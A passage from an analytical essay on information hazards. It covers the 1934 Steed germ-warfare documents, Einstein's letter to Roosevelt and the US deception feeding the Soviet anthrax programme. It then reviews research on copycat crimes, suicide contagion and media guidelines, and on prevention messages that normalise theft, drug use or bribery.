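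Papers Past's *Germs as New War Weapon* quotes Steed as writing that he could "find no serious reason to doubt their genuineness". His editor, in a note that Nordmann quotes, admitted that he could not verify the information directly, but argued that even a forgery would have "a sinister significance", because somebody had thought it worth making.

Papers Past's *War Horrors* reports that the German government denied everything, including the existence of the department, and called the article "a crime against Europe and humanity". Two days later Stanley Baldwin, answering a question to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that he had seen the allegations and the denial, and that the government already kept the vulnerability of the London Underground under constant observation (Hansard, 1934).

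The papers probably weren't what Steed believed. He seems to have destroyed them in 1939, but in 1992 the epidemiologist Martin Hugh-Jones studied what Steed had published from them and concluded that the experiments lacked proper controls and were scientifically worthless. According to Airminded's *The Wickham Steed affair in popular culture*, Hugh-Jones suspected that over-enthusiastic students from a Berlin course on biological warfare had carried out the experiments without orders. He also thought Nazis or their opponents might have forged the papers.

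Nordmann is even more sceptical. The notes from Paris look hastily scribbled, yet they include bacterial counts as exact as 1,124,781. The agents would also have had to work for hours at one of the busiest places in the city without being questioned. Nordmann considers whether Germany planted the story to seem stronger than it was, or whether Steed, who had worked in British propaganda during the First World War, wanted to alarm the public. He has no direct evidence for either theory.

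British officials took the article seriously anyway. Three bacteriologists advised the Medical Research Council that germ warfare was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. They also said a country planning such an attack would run experiments much like those in Steed's documents. The similarity is only limited evidence that the documents were genuine, because a well-informed forger would have described the same experiments. The government gradually began to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

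Britain turned to making germ weapons after France fell in 1940. Lord Hankey, who had helped handle the official response to Steed's article, urged Winston Churchill to investigate germ weapons "so as to put ourselves in a position to retaliate", according to The War Zone's *The British had a plan to drop anthrax laced cattle feed*. Churchill agreed, and scientists at Porton Down, a secret government laboratory, chose anthrax. By 1942 they had a plan to attack German cattle with it.

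Churchill's decision came six years after Steed's article, although Nordmann writes that Britain "quickly" began a serious offensive programme in response to the supposed German threat. The German victory in France explains the decision much better. British intelligence had also received reports of Soviet germ bombs in 1924 and 1925, so the idea was familiar before Steed wrote. Even without him, a government at war with Hitler would very likely have worried about germ weapons. His article may still have saved the programme time. By 1940 officials and scientists had spent several years thinking about the subject, and studying how to defend against a germ attack had also taught people something about how to make one.

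A University of Oxford catalogue shows that Steed's article was still being cited in November 1944, in a report by George Merck, who led the American germ weapons effort during the war. There is no good way to tell whether the article influenced the French programme because, as Nordmann notes, little information about that programme survives. Nordmann also quotes a French book by the Sartory brothers, who could not swear that the documents were genuine but felt they had no right to doubt them.

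### How a doubtful report can start a real programme

Steed's editor, the three bacteriologists and the Sartory brothers were all unsure that the threat existed, but they thought that ignoring a real threat would be worse than preparing for an imaginary one. This reasoning can be sensible for a single government.

Suppose officials think there is a 15% chance that a rival is developing a germ weapon. They believe that facing the weapon unprepared would mean a loss four times the cost of a programme of their own, and that the programme would prevent that loss. They should therefore start one if the chance is above 25%. An article then appears that they consider only 20% likely to be genuine. If it is genuine, the rival is certainly developing the weapon, and if it isn't, the chance remains 15%. The new estimate is 20% plus 15% of the remaining 80%, or 32%, so the officials now have good reason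 to start a programme because of an article they believe is probably fake.

But the rival may reason the same way. A programme that one government regards as a precaution gives the other better evidence than any magazine article could. Secrecy makes this worse, because each side sees only fragments of the other's programme and has to guess its purpose.

The historian Erhard Geissler, whom Nordmann cites, argues that German biological weapons research during the Second World War was a response to work in Britain, France, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union. When Germany overran France in 1940, it captured French laboratories, and a small German laboratory set up that year continued some of the French experiments. French scientists' statements convinced their German interrogators that Britain was probably planning to use germs. Reports also reached Berlin that British aircraft were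 dropping potato-eating beetles on German fields. Geissler found that most of Germany's intelligence on the American programme was wrong.

In May 1942, while British scientists were preparing to retaliate in case Germany attacked with germs, Hitler ordered that German research on germ weapons be strictly defensive. Some German scientists may have ignored him, since he had to repeat the order the following year. A witness at the Nuremberg trials claimed that the high command reversed the policy in July 1943.

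In June 1934, General Sir Ian Hamilton objected to blaming only Germany, since every European general staff was supposed to prepare for war "to the last bottle of poison". His letter, quoted in Papers Past's *Modern Warfare*, said that if war came, the fault would lie with people who tried to convince nations that their neighbours had evil intentions. He was badly wrong about the coming war, because Germany's government did have evil intentions. A warning about Nazi rearmament was reasonable in 1934, even if Steed's documents were worthless. But Hamilton was right that one country's preparations could be used to justify another's.

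### A letter to the President

One response to these problems is to give a warning privately, and only to responsible people who can act on it. The letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939 is a good test of this advice because it went to President Franklin Roosevelt, an elected leader with the power to respond and no wish to start a war of conquest.

German chemists had reported in January 1939 that they had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in the United States, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction six years earlier and understood that a bomb might now be possible. After consulting two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, he wrote a letter for Einstein to sign. The letter warned that Germany might build atomic bombs and suggested that the United States start its own programme. Alexander Sachs, an economist, delivered it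 in October.

The letter used both mechanisms. It had to advertise the weapon, since Roosevelt needed to know it was possible, but it gave him a reason to act mainly by raising the prospect of a German bomb. Unlike most of the warnings discussed so far, it also openly asked for a weapons programme, and Roosevelt took from it the lesson Szilard intended.

Einstein's letter had little immediate effect. The government formed a committee on uranium, whose first budget was $6,000, and the full-scale effort to build a bomb did not begin until 1942. A 1941 report by a British scientific committee known as MAUD, which concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, did much more to persuade American officials. Without the letter, they would still have received that report and American physicists would still have known about fission, so the United States would probably have built a bomb anyway. The letter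 may have brought it forward by some months, which could have mattered a great deal because the first bombs were ready only weeks before the war ended.

The German threat was much smaller than Szilard had feared. Late in the war, the American intelligence mission Alsos investigated German science and found that Germany had failed to build an atomic bomb. If fear of Germany had been the only reason for the American project, it should have stopped by May 1945, when Germany surrendered. The United States instead tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. By then the project had thousands of staff and an enormous budget, and the United States was still fighting Japan.

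Szilard could not control the use of the bomb that his warning had helped create. In July 1945 he circulated a petition, which 70 scientists on the project signed, asking President Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it a chance to accept before using the bomb. The petition never got through the chain of command to Truman. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

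Following the advice to warn only responsible decision-makers therefore avoids giving ideas to a terrorist group or a hostile army doctor, but it can still prompt a weapons programme. A responsible leader who hears that an enemy may soon have a devastating weapon, and that no defence exists, has a strong reason to build the same weapon. He also controls far more money and talent than the people the secrecy was meant to exclude. In terms of the three factors, the letter reached the audience with the most resources in the world and raised its probability of acting.

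Another drawback of keeping a warning private is that outsiders can't check it. Sceptics challenged Steed's article within days of its publication, but no one outside a small circle could tell Roosevelt whether Germany was really close to a bomb. The physicists best placed to advise him were mostly refugees with good reason to fear the worst.

It would still be unfair to judge Szilard by what Alsos discovered years later. In 1939 Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and fission had been discovered there. If Germany had built a bomb first, his letter would look like one of the most valuable warnings in history. He was probably right to warn Roosevelt on the evidence he had, even though the warning contributed to a weapon that still existed after the German threat had ended.

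### American deception and the Soviet anthrax programme

A later case suggests that a government can react to a lie about its rival as it would to the truth. After President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, American intelligence fed the Soviet Union false reports that the work was continuing in secret. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asks whether the Americans had been "a little too clever", because the reports may have encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own programme.

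Milton Leitenberg, the critic of American bioterrorism warnings, and Raymond Zilinskas took a similar view in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. They believe that the deception at least led Soviet officials to produce more of an anthrax weapon, and that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax programme, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

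The argument rests largely on timing. The Soviet leadership stepped up its biological weapons work in January 1973, at about the time the false reports arrived. But the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* dates the decision to expand the programme massively to the end of 1971, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* dates the programme's start to the 1920s. The deception therefore can't have started the programme, and it may not have caused the main expansion. It could more plausibly have influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made and how willing its leaders were to continue after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the work, in April 1972.

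The Soviet Union would almost certainly have had a large, illegal programme even without the false reports. Soviet leaders might have distrusted Nixon's announcement anyway, since they themselves were about to sign a ban they had no intention of keeping. At most, the deception probably gave them what looked like proof of their suspicions.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes false reports like these, but they may be especially harmful when they work by making a country fear its rival. A country with a real programme can reassure its rival by closing the programme. The United States had already closed its own, and the false reports undid any reassurance this might have given.

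## Copycat acts after news coverage: what has been measured

Hijackings, shootings and suicides are common enough to count, and news coverage of them has known dates, so researchers can test for a copycat effect, a rise in similar acts caused by publicity about an earlier one. Secret weapons programmes are too rare and too well hidden for anyone to measure how much publicity contributed to them. Two poisonings from the 1980s show why testing for a copycat effect is difficult.

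### The Tylenol murders

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. The murders were never solved. Police drove through the streets telling residents to throw the product away, and the story dominated the national news.

George Church's *Copycats Are on the Prowl*, published in Time around Halloween, reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had counted 270 suspected cases of product tampering across the United States in the month after the deaths. They included pins in chocolate bars, acid in eye drops and a poisoned painkiller that nearly killed a man in Colorado. But the FDA had so far judged only 36, or about one in eight, to be "hardcore, true tamperings". Frightened people were blaming ordinary headaches and nausea on poison.

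Retellings have tended to leave out the smaller number. Time's *Tylenol Tragedies* (2009), for example, cites 270 "different incidents of product-tampering" as evidence of many copycats without mentioning the 36. The larger number mostly reflects how closely people were inspecting their food and medicine.

Even 36 may be too many, because the person who reports a pin in a chocolate bar may have put it there. The sociologist Joel Best investigated claims since 1958 that strangers had poisoned or booby-trapped Halloween sweets. In 1985 he reported that he could not find one substantiated case of a child killed or seriously hurt by a treat collected from door to door. Dave Roos, describing this work for History.com, writes that the reports of blades, pins and poison turned out to be hoaxes by children or adults. The hoaxers were also responding to publicity, but they wasted police time and did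 far less harm than a copycat murderer would have.

The number of cases rose again in 1986, when another person died from poisoned Tylenol. David Lance, a security manager at the food company Heinz, wrote in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1988) that the FDA dealt with nearly 1,700 tamperings and hoaxes in 1986, and that complaints increased thirteenfold. He called tampering "a copycat crime" and claimed that sensational reports of a threat nearly always led to more threats. He may well have been right, but he didn't compare this with periods of quieter coverage, and he worked for an industry with an interest in keeping such stories out of the news.

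A case from 1986 shows how hard it is to tell what a copycat has copied. That March, rat poison turned up in Contac cold capsules and two other products from the same manufacturer. The head of the FDA blamed a "copycat" inspired by the Tylenol murders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Company Halts Capsule Sales; Poison Found* (1986). But the culprit, Edward Marks, wanted to profit from a fall in the company's share price. He may have learned from the Tylenol case that a few poisoned capsules could cost a drug company a fortune.

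In June, two people in Washington State died from cyanide in painkillers. A jury later convicted Stella Nickell, who had poisoned her husband for insurance money and put more poisoned capsules in shops to make his death look like the work of a random killer. Without the earlier murders to give her a cover story, she might have killed her husband in some other way, but the second victim, a stranger, would probably have lived.

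### The Oregon salad bars

In September and October 1984, members of a religious commune contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with *Salmonella*. They were testing a way to keep voters at home during a local election. The poisoning made 751 people ill, but nobody died. Health officials at first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant staff, and they learned that the commune was responsible only in 1985, after its leaders fell out.

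Török and colleagues published the full medical account, *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination*, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1997. Later writers often attribute the 13-year delay to officials' fear of imitators. This is plausible, and the criminal case can't account for most of the delay because it ended in 1986. But the paper's abstract gives no reason for the timing, so the explanation remains unproven.

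If officials did hope to prevent imitation, they could withhold only the details, because the attack was already public. A congressman accused the commune in a speech in early 1985, and its guru repeated the charge at a press conference that September. Newspapers also covered the prosecution of two of its leaders, which ended in July 1986 with pleas rather than a trial. Anyone who followed the news could learn that a small group had made hundreds of people ill by contaminating salad bars. Delaying the paper withheld the epidemiology, which was mainly useful to other investigators. The abstract presents the outbreak as a lesson in how to investigate deliberate contamination and in how vulnerable self-service food is, a lesson doctors did not have for more than a decade.

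### Why a cluster does not prove imitation

Similar crimes can occur close together by chance, but people who notice them tend to assume that the first caused the second. Suppose that some kind of attack happens at random, once a fortnight on average. The chance that another will follow within 13 days of any given attack is 1 − e^(−13/14), or about 60%, so more than half of the attacks would seem to have a copycat even though none did.

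A shared cause can also produce a cluster. Hot weather, a recession, a war or a newly available weapon may push several people towards the same act in the same month. Reporting complicates the counts further, as the Tylenol figures show, because a famous case makes police and journalists record incidents they would otherwise have ignored. Violence can also cause coverage. Editors send more reporters to a conflict when they expect it to get worse, so heavy coverage may come before more attacks without causing them.

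Even if publicity does trigger acts, it may add fewer than it seems to, because some might have happened later anyway. Someone who had already decided to act might do so this week instead of next month, which would produce a cluster followed by a quiet period. To find out whether publicity adds to the total, researchers have to track events long enough to see whether the numbers later fall below normal.

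### Aircraft hijackings

In *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), Robert Holden studied hijacking attempts between 1968 and 1972, when they were unusually common in the United States. Some hijackers wanted to be flown somewhere, usually Cuba, while others demanded a ransom. Holden built a mathematical model in which each hijacking could temporarily raise the rate of later attempts, and tested whether it fit the dates better than one in which past hijackings had no effect.

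One study found that successful hijackings in the United States led to further attempts of the same type. For example, a successful ransom hijacking was followed by more demands for ransom. Unsuccessful hijackings had no detectable effect.

Successful hijackings seemed to produce imitators, while failed ones did not, even though both made the news. This suggests that hearing about the crime was not enough to inspire it, and that potential hijackers were learning what worked. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared, and several hijackers over the following year also demanded money and parachutes. They could have learned from his example both that the plan was possible and roughly how to carry it out, so inspiration is hard to separate from direct information in these cases.

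The main weakness of Holden's study is that he inferred the influence of publicity from the dates of the hijackings and did not measure how much coverage each one received. Other hijackings might have followed a successful one because airport security was lax that season. Later hijackings tended to be of the same type as the earlier ones, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since lax security should have helped both types. A change in relations with Cuba might also explain the match, because it could have affected only the hijackers who wanted to go there.

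### Mass shootings

Sherry Towers and colleagues modelled American attacks in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015). Their records of mass killings, defined as incidents with at least four deaths, covered 2006 to 2013. In their model, each attack raises the risk of another, and the increase fades with time. They estimated that each mass killing with firearms led to an average of at least 0.30 further mass killings and that the raised risk lasted 13 days on average. Each school shooting led to an average of at least 0.22 more, and the raised risk also lasted 13 days on average.

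By a rough calculation, a mass killing with firearms would at first raise the daily risk of another to nearly half above the background rate. These killings happened about once every two weeks, or 0.071 times a day. If earlier killings set off 30% of them, the background rate was about 0.05 a day. A new killing would at first add 0.30 ÷ 13, or 0.023 a day. After 13 days, a little over a third of that addition would remain.

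Towers and colleagues also examined shootings in which at least three people were hit but usually fewer died. These are much more frequent and rarely make national news, and the researchers found no contagion among them. They suggested that national coverage might explain the difference. That is reasonable, but they did not measure coverage, and the two kinds of shooting differ in other ways. Many of the less deadly ones arise from local disputes, and the people involved may care little about what a stranger did in another state.

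*Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (2018), by Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek, analysed the same period but concluded that the killings were spread through time much as chance would predict. Towers and two colleagues replied that year that Lankford and Tomek had grouped the killings into blocks of time, which discards exact dates and can hide a modest effect. The objection is statistically sound, but an effect that appears under only one of two reasonable methods is not very secure, especially when it rests on fewer than 200 shootings.

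In *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (2021), James Alan Fox and colleagues modelled news coverage and mass public shootings from 2000 to 2018, allowing each to affect the other. Shootings greatly increased coverage, but coverage had no detectable effect on when the next shooting took place.

These models look for effects over days or weeks, but imitation may take much longer. Ralph Larkin, in *The Columbine Legacy* (2009), examined 12 school rampage shootings in the United States between the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School and the end of 2007. In eight of them, the attackers referred directly to Columbine. Some had been young children in 1999. A model that looks two weeks ahead would miss almost all of this influence. The attackers' references to Columbine are better evidence of imitation than a cluster of dates, but they leave open whether the attackers would have killed anyway and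 only borrowed Columbine's imagery.

### How Jetter separates cause from correlation

The economist Michael Jetter has tried to separate the effect of news coverage on violence from the effect of violence on coverage. *The Inadvertent Consequences of Al-Qaeda News Coverage* (2019) compares American television coverage of al-Qaeda after September 2001 with the group's later attacks. Finding that attacks followed heavy coverage would not be enough to show that coverage caused them, since both might rise whenever a conflict intensified.

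Jetter therefore looked for an instrumental variable, which is economists' term for an outside influence, in this case one that changed the coverage but had no other connection with al-Qaeda's plans. He chose deaths in natural disasters around the world. An evening news programme has a fixed length, so when an earthquake kills thousands of people, there is less time for al-Qaeda, whatever the group is doing.

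Jetter first estimated how much al-Qaeda coverage fell when disaster deaths rose. He then tested whether al-Qaeda carried out fewer attacks after days when disasters had reduced its coverage. By dividing the fall in attacks by the fall in coverage, he estimated that one minute of al-Qaeda coverage in a 30-minute programme led to about one additional attack in the following week, with an average of 4.9 casualties. An earlier paper of his, *The Effect of Media Attention on Terrorism* (2017), used *New York Times* coverage from 1970 to 2012 and also found that more attention to terrorism in a country led to more attacks there.

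This design is much better than just checking whether attacks follow coverage, but it assumes that disasters affect al-Qaeda only through the news. A large earthquake in Pakistan could kill militants, block roads or keep the army busy, which would directly change the number of attacks. Disasters also displace other stories, including reports of American military operations that might provoke retaliation.

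The timing also casts doubt on what the estimate means, because few groups could conceive, plan and carry out a bombing within a week of seeing themselves on American television. Coverage more likely affected when al-Qaeda used attacks it had already prepared, perhaps because its leaders wanted to strike while they had the world's attention. If so, some of the additional attacks would have happened anyway, a few weeks later. And because al-Qaeda already existed and wanted to kill people, we can learn little from the result about whether coverage can create a new group of that kind.

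Jetter and Jay Walker applied the same method to American shootings in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (2018). They used coverage on ABC's evening news from January 2013 to June 2016 and estimated that an average level of coverage caused about three mass shootings in the following week, or 55% of all those in their data. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Fox and colleagues. Fox and colleagues studied public massacres, while Jetter and Walker used a much broader category that includes many family killings and street disputes, which makes their result harder to believe. It would mean that a single news programme caused most shootings of a kind that national television generally ignores.

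### Suicide reporting

The evidence is best for suicide, partly because there are many deaths and official records are good. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, in *Association between Suicide Reporting in the Media and Suicide* (2020), reviewed 31 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media reports. They based their main estimates on the 20 with a lower risk of bias.

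| What the media reported | Studies | Change in suicides | 95% confidence interval | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | 14 | +13% | +8% to +18% | 28 days |
| A celebrity's suicide, counting only later deaths by the same method | 11 | +30% | +18% to +44% | 28 days |
| Suicide in general, for each additional article | 5 | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% | 1 day |

In a country where 1,000 people die by suicide in an ordinary month, a 13% increase would mean about 130 more deaths in the month after a celebrity's suicide. A recession or a change of season might raise the total number of suicides (the first row), but there is no reason to expect either to particularly increase suicides by the method the celebrity used (the second row). Some people who would have died by suicide anyway may have switched to that method, which would raise the second figure but not the first.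 Together, the two results are fairly convincing evidence of imitation.

The third row is much less clear, because the estimated effect of a single article is tiny and compatible with no effect. If the estimate were accurate, 60 articles would together produce an increase of about 13%, roughly the celebrity effect. But the studies followed people for a median of only one day and could not establish whether such small effects add up. Celebrity deaths also differ from ordinary ones in more than the amount of coverage, since many people feel that they knew the person and some are grieving.

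The main weakness of these studies is that they compare totals for whole populations. They show that more people died after the coverage, but generally not whether those people had seen it. The results also varied considerably from study to study. The 13% increase is an average over very different celebrities, countries and styles of reporting, so it poorly predicts the effect of any one celebrity's death.

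### Whether the wording matters

If the way a story is told affects what people do, editors can reduce the harm while still reporting the news. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to put suicide stories in prominent positions, describe the method, use sensational language or offer a single simple explanation. It also asks them to tell readers where to find help and to publish stories about people who have coped with a crisis.

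In the 1980s newspapers in Vienna reported suicides on the city's underground railway dramatically and at length, and the number of cases rose. In 1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention gave journalists reporting guidelines, which they largely followed. Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck reported in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (1998) that suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of 1987.

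The fall was steep, but it was in one city and involved small numbers. The association also acted when cases were unusually high, so some decline was likely anyway. Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck studied the whole country in *Assessing the Impact of Media Guidelines for Reporting on Suicides in Austria* (2007). They estimated that about 81 fewer people a year died by suicide after the guidelines appeared, with a clearer effect in regions where newspapers cooperated most. This pattern makes coincidence less likely, although the estimate's plausible range was wide.

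Some coverage may protect people. In *Role of Media Reports in Completed and Prevented Suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared 497 Austrian press reports with the suicides that followed them. Repeated reports of the same death were associated with an increase in suicides, while articles about someone who had considered suicide but not acted on it were associated with a decrease. The researchers called this possible protective effect the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who despairs of finding love until three boys remind him of another way forward.

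Stories of hope and recovery might appear at calmer times, so experiments are a useful check. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined randomised trials in *Effects of Media Stories of Hope and Recovery* (2022) and found that such stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts for a short time among people who were already vulnerable, but had no clear effect on whether people intended to seek help. The trials did not measure deaths, which are far too rare to count in studies of that size.

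In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song about a man who calls a suicide prevention line and recovers. Its title was the line's telephone number. A 2021 paper by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues examined the 34 days when the song received the most attention. The line received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9%, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a decrease of 5.5%. The rise in calls is easy to attribute to the song, but its effect on suicides is less certain because suicide rates vary from month to month for many reasons.

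Advice on covering other crimes rests on much less evidence. Because many mass killers want to be famous, Lankford and Eric Madfis (2018) proposed that the media stop naming them and showing their faces but report everything else. The public would lose little information. Nobody has yet shown that this reduces the number of shootings, and it might take a long time to find out because there are so few attacks each year.

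Silence would sometimes be worse than publicity. In the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin, Lance advised investigators to avoid the press until they knew the facts, because he said nearly all tampering threats were hoaxes. He added that people who intend to poison a product usually give no warning. In Chicago in 1982, people had poisoned capsules in their homes, and the only quick way to get rid of them was to tell everyone. The murders also led to tamper-evident packaging and a federal law against tampering, so the publicity that may have inspired a few poisoners also helped make the crime harder to commit.

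### Reports of acts and warnings about acts

All these studies concern coverage of acts that had already happened. Such coverage gives people someone to identify with, proof that the act is possible, and often evidence that it brings fame or money. A warning about an attack that has never happened provides none of these. If Holden was right that only successful hijackings attracted imitators, a hypothetical attack might attract very few. But in his 1999 memo, al-Zawahiri attributed al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons to warnings, when no terrorist group had yet killed large numbers of people with such weapons.

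The audiences also differ. News of a celebrity's suicide reaches millions of people, some of whom are already in crisis, and a small change in each person's risk shows up in national statistics. A warning about a new weapon may matter only to a handful of groups or governments, so it could have a serious effect without producing any cases to count. Neither the 13% increase after celebrity suicides nor the 0.30 further killings estimated by Towers and colleagues can be used to estimate the harm from such a warning. Public campaigns against drug use or theft are somewhat more comparable, because they warn people about an act in the hope of preventing it, and researchers can compare people who received the message with people who did not.

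## Prevention messages that make the harmful act seem normal

An official who warns that many people steal from a park is also telling visitors that stealing there is common. Some visitors may conclude that it can't be very serious, or that one more theft will make no difference. This fits the definition of spirit hazard more closely than anything discussed so far, because the warning changes what a group regards as normal. The effect is also easier to separate from the effect of learning a method. Someone who hears about a successful hijacking may learn how to carry one out, but nobody needs instructions to pocket a stone or pay a bribe. If a warning leads more people to do these things, it has probably made them more willing.

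### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, and injunctive norms, which are what people commonly approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict, as when most drivers break a speed limit that most of them support. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) explain that people follow descriptive norms because copying the majority is usually sensible, and injunctive norms because they want approval and fear disapproval. On their theory, a norm directly affects a person's behaviour only when that person is thinking about it.

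Campaigners often bring the two norms into conflict. To win support for action, they stress how widespread a problem is, as when American officials announced that more than 3 million young people smoked. Young people who hear this learn that smoking is a problem, but also that millions of people their age do it. The figure may be accurate, which makes this a norm hazard in Bostrom's sense.

### Signs against theft

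Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona often take home pieces of fossilised wood. The park's signs warned them that theft was removing 14 tons a year. Cialdini and colleagues suspected that this warning encouraged theft, and tested four other signs on 2,655 visitors over five weekends. They put the signs at the start of paths at three sites, changed them every two hours, and each time laid out 20 pieces of wood along the path to count how many disappeared.

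| Wording of the sign | Norm | Pieces stolen | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | Descriptive | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | Descriptive | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | Injunctive | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | Injunctive | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

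The theft rate was nearly five times as high with the sign about past thieves as with the request not to remove wood. This is good evidence that the request worked better, but weaker evidence that mentioning thieves encourages theft. The closest comparison is with the sign about the honest majority, which had a 5% theft rate. At that rate, visitors would have stolen 12 of the 240 pieces instead of 19, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The researchers also counted stolen pieces rather than thieves, and one visitor could have taken several.

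Every path had a sign, so the experiment can't show whether visitors took more wood with the warning than they would have with no sign. A Macmillan textbook caption, *Sign used in a field experiment in Petrified Forest National Park*, states that they did, but the 2006 paper reports no such comparison.

A similar test on trails in California's Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks did include a comparison with no sign. According to Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs*, 30.9% of hikers left the trail when there was no sign, 18.7% when a sign mentioned the many past visitors who had done so, and 5% when a sign directly asked them not to. Mentioning other people's bad behaviour worked less well than a direct request, but much better than having no sign.

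The managers of the Petrified Forest kept their signs because they believed visitors who had told rangers that hearing about widespread theft would make them less likely to steal. Cialdini and colleagues were understandably disappointed, since people often misjudge what influences them. But the experiment had not shown that the park would be better off with no signs.

The park could also have told visitors, accurately, that most people take no wood. At most 55 of the 2,655 visitors, or about 2%, took one of the test pieces. Because the park had roughly a million visitors a year, even a small share of them could remove tons of wood. A sign about the tonnage would be accurate too, but unlike a sign about the honest majority, it wouldn't make theft look unusual.

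### The American anti-drug campaign

Between 1998 and 2004, Congress gave more than $1.2 billion to a national advertising campaign against drug use by young people, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The campaign bought enough advertising for the average young person to see about two and a half adverts a week.

*Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006) is the official evaluation, and *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) presents its main results in a medical journal. Interviewers visited 8,117 people aged 9 to 18 at home and returned for three more rounds, the last with 5,126 people. They played adverts on a laptop and asked which ones each person remembered.

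The main analysis covered people aged 12½ or older who had never tried marijuana. Those who remembered many adverts might already have differed from the others, so the researchers adjusted for factors such as school results, friends' drug use and taste for risk. They then checked whether people who remembered more adverts at one interview had different attitudes at the next.

Orwin and colleagues found little sign that the adverts had helped. Through most of the campaign, young people who had seen more of them later had weaker norms against marijuana and believed that more of their peers used it. The evidence that more of them started using marijuana is less consistent. GAO's report, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, mentions higher rates of starting in one round of the survey. Over the whole campaign, the increase appeared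 only in certain groups, including girls and those aged 12½ to 13. The adverts had no detectable effect on people who already used marijuana.

Orwin and colleagues suggested that the campaign had made marijuana use seem more common. A teenager who keeps seeing warnings about marijuana may reasonably infer that many people smoke it, even if the adverts include no statistics. Cialdini and colleagues cite a school programme in which pupils practised refusing classmates' repeated offers of alcohol. Afterwards the pupils believed drinking was more common than they had previously thought.

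Any such effect nationwide was probably small. In 2000, 57.8% of those who had never tried marijuana thought few other young people used it regularly. In the first half of 2004, after more than four years of adverts, the figure was 57.2%. If the campaign had made marijuana use look much more common, this share should have fallen, unless something else offset the change.

Other explanations are possible. Teenagers may have resented being told what to do, or those who were becoming curious about marijuana may have paid more attention to adverts about it. The statistical adjustments make the second explanation less likely but can't exclude it.

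Researchers who have studied the same campaign also disagree. Scheier (2011) reported positive effects. A systematic review, *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, includes a study of 2,993 adolescents in which those who liked the adverts later used less cannabis, but only if they already used it. People who like an anti-drug advert may be more ready to stop anyway.

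In October 2002, partly because of the early results, the campaign switched to adverts about the harm marijuana does. Orwin and colleagues found no evidence that the new adverts worked better, and people who saw more of them may have been more likely to start using marijuana. A later version, "Above the Influence", linked avoiding drugs with ambition and independence. Slater and colleagues, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, found that young people who had seen it were less likely to take up marijuana. They acknowledged that their study, like the one by Hornik and colleagues, relied on self-reports and correlations.

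Anti-smoking campaigns also had different results depending on the message. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed young Americans who had seen two of them. Those who remembered the "truth" campaign were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke", which the tobacco industry sponsored, were more likely to say they intended to smoke soon, though no more likely to start.

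### Bribery in Lagos

*The Curse of Good Intentions* (Cheeseman and Peiffer, 2021) randomly assigned people to receive a message or no message. This makes it better than the other two experiments at showing whether a warning can be worse than no warning.

The researchers recruited a representative sample of people in Lagos, Nigeria, in December 2019 and January 2020. Each person read one of five paragraphs about corruption, or nothing. Then 200 people from each of these six groups, 1,200 in all, played a game for real money. The player and an unseen stranger each had $5. By paying a $1.50 bribe to a third party, the player could take the stranger's $5 and leave with $8.50. The stranger didn't exist, but the players didn't know this, and they kept what they won.

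In the group that read nothing, 41% paid the bribe, compared with 48% of those who read a message. A paragraph about how widespread corruption was raised the probability of bribery by 13 percentage points, and one about religious leaders condemning corruption raised it by 10. The other three, on the government's successes against corruption, the harm to local communities and the theft of people's taxes, had no statistically significant effect overall. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, counts three harmful messages in its review, but only two passed Cheeseman and Peiffer's significance test, even though they accepted results that chance would produce up to one time in ten, while most researchers accept one in twenty.

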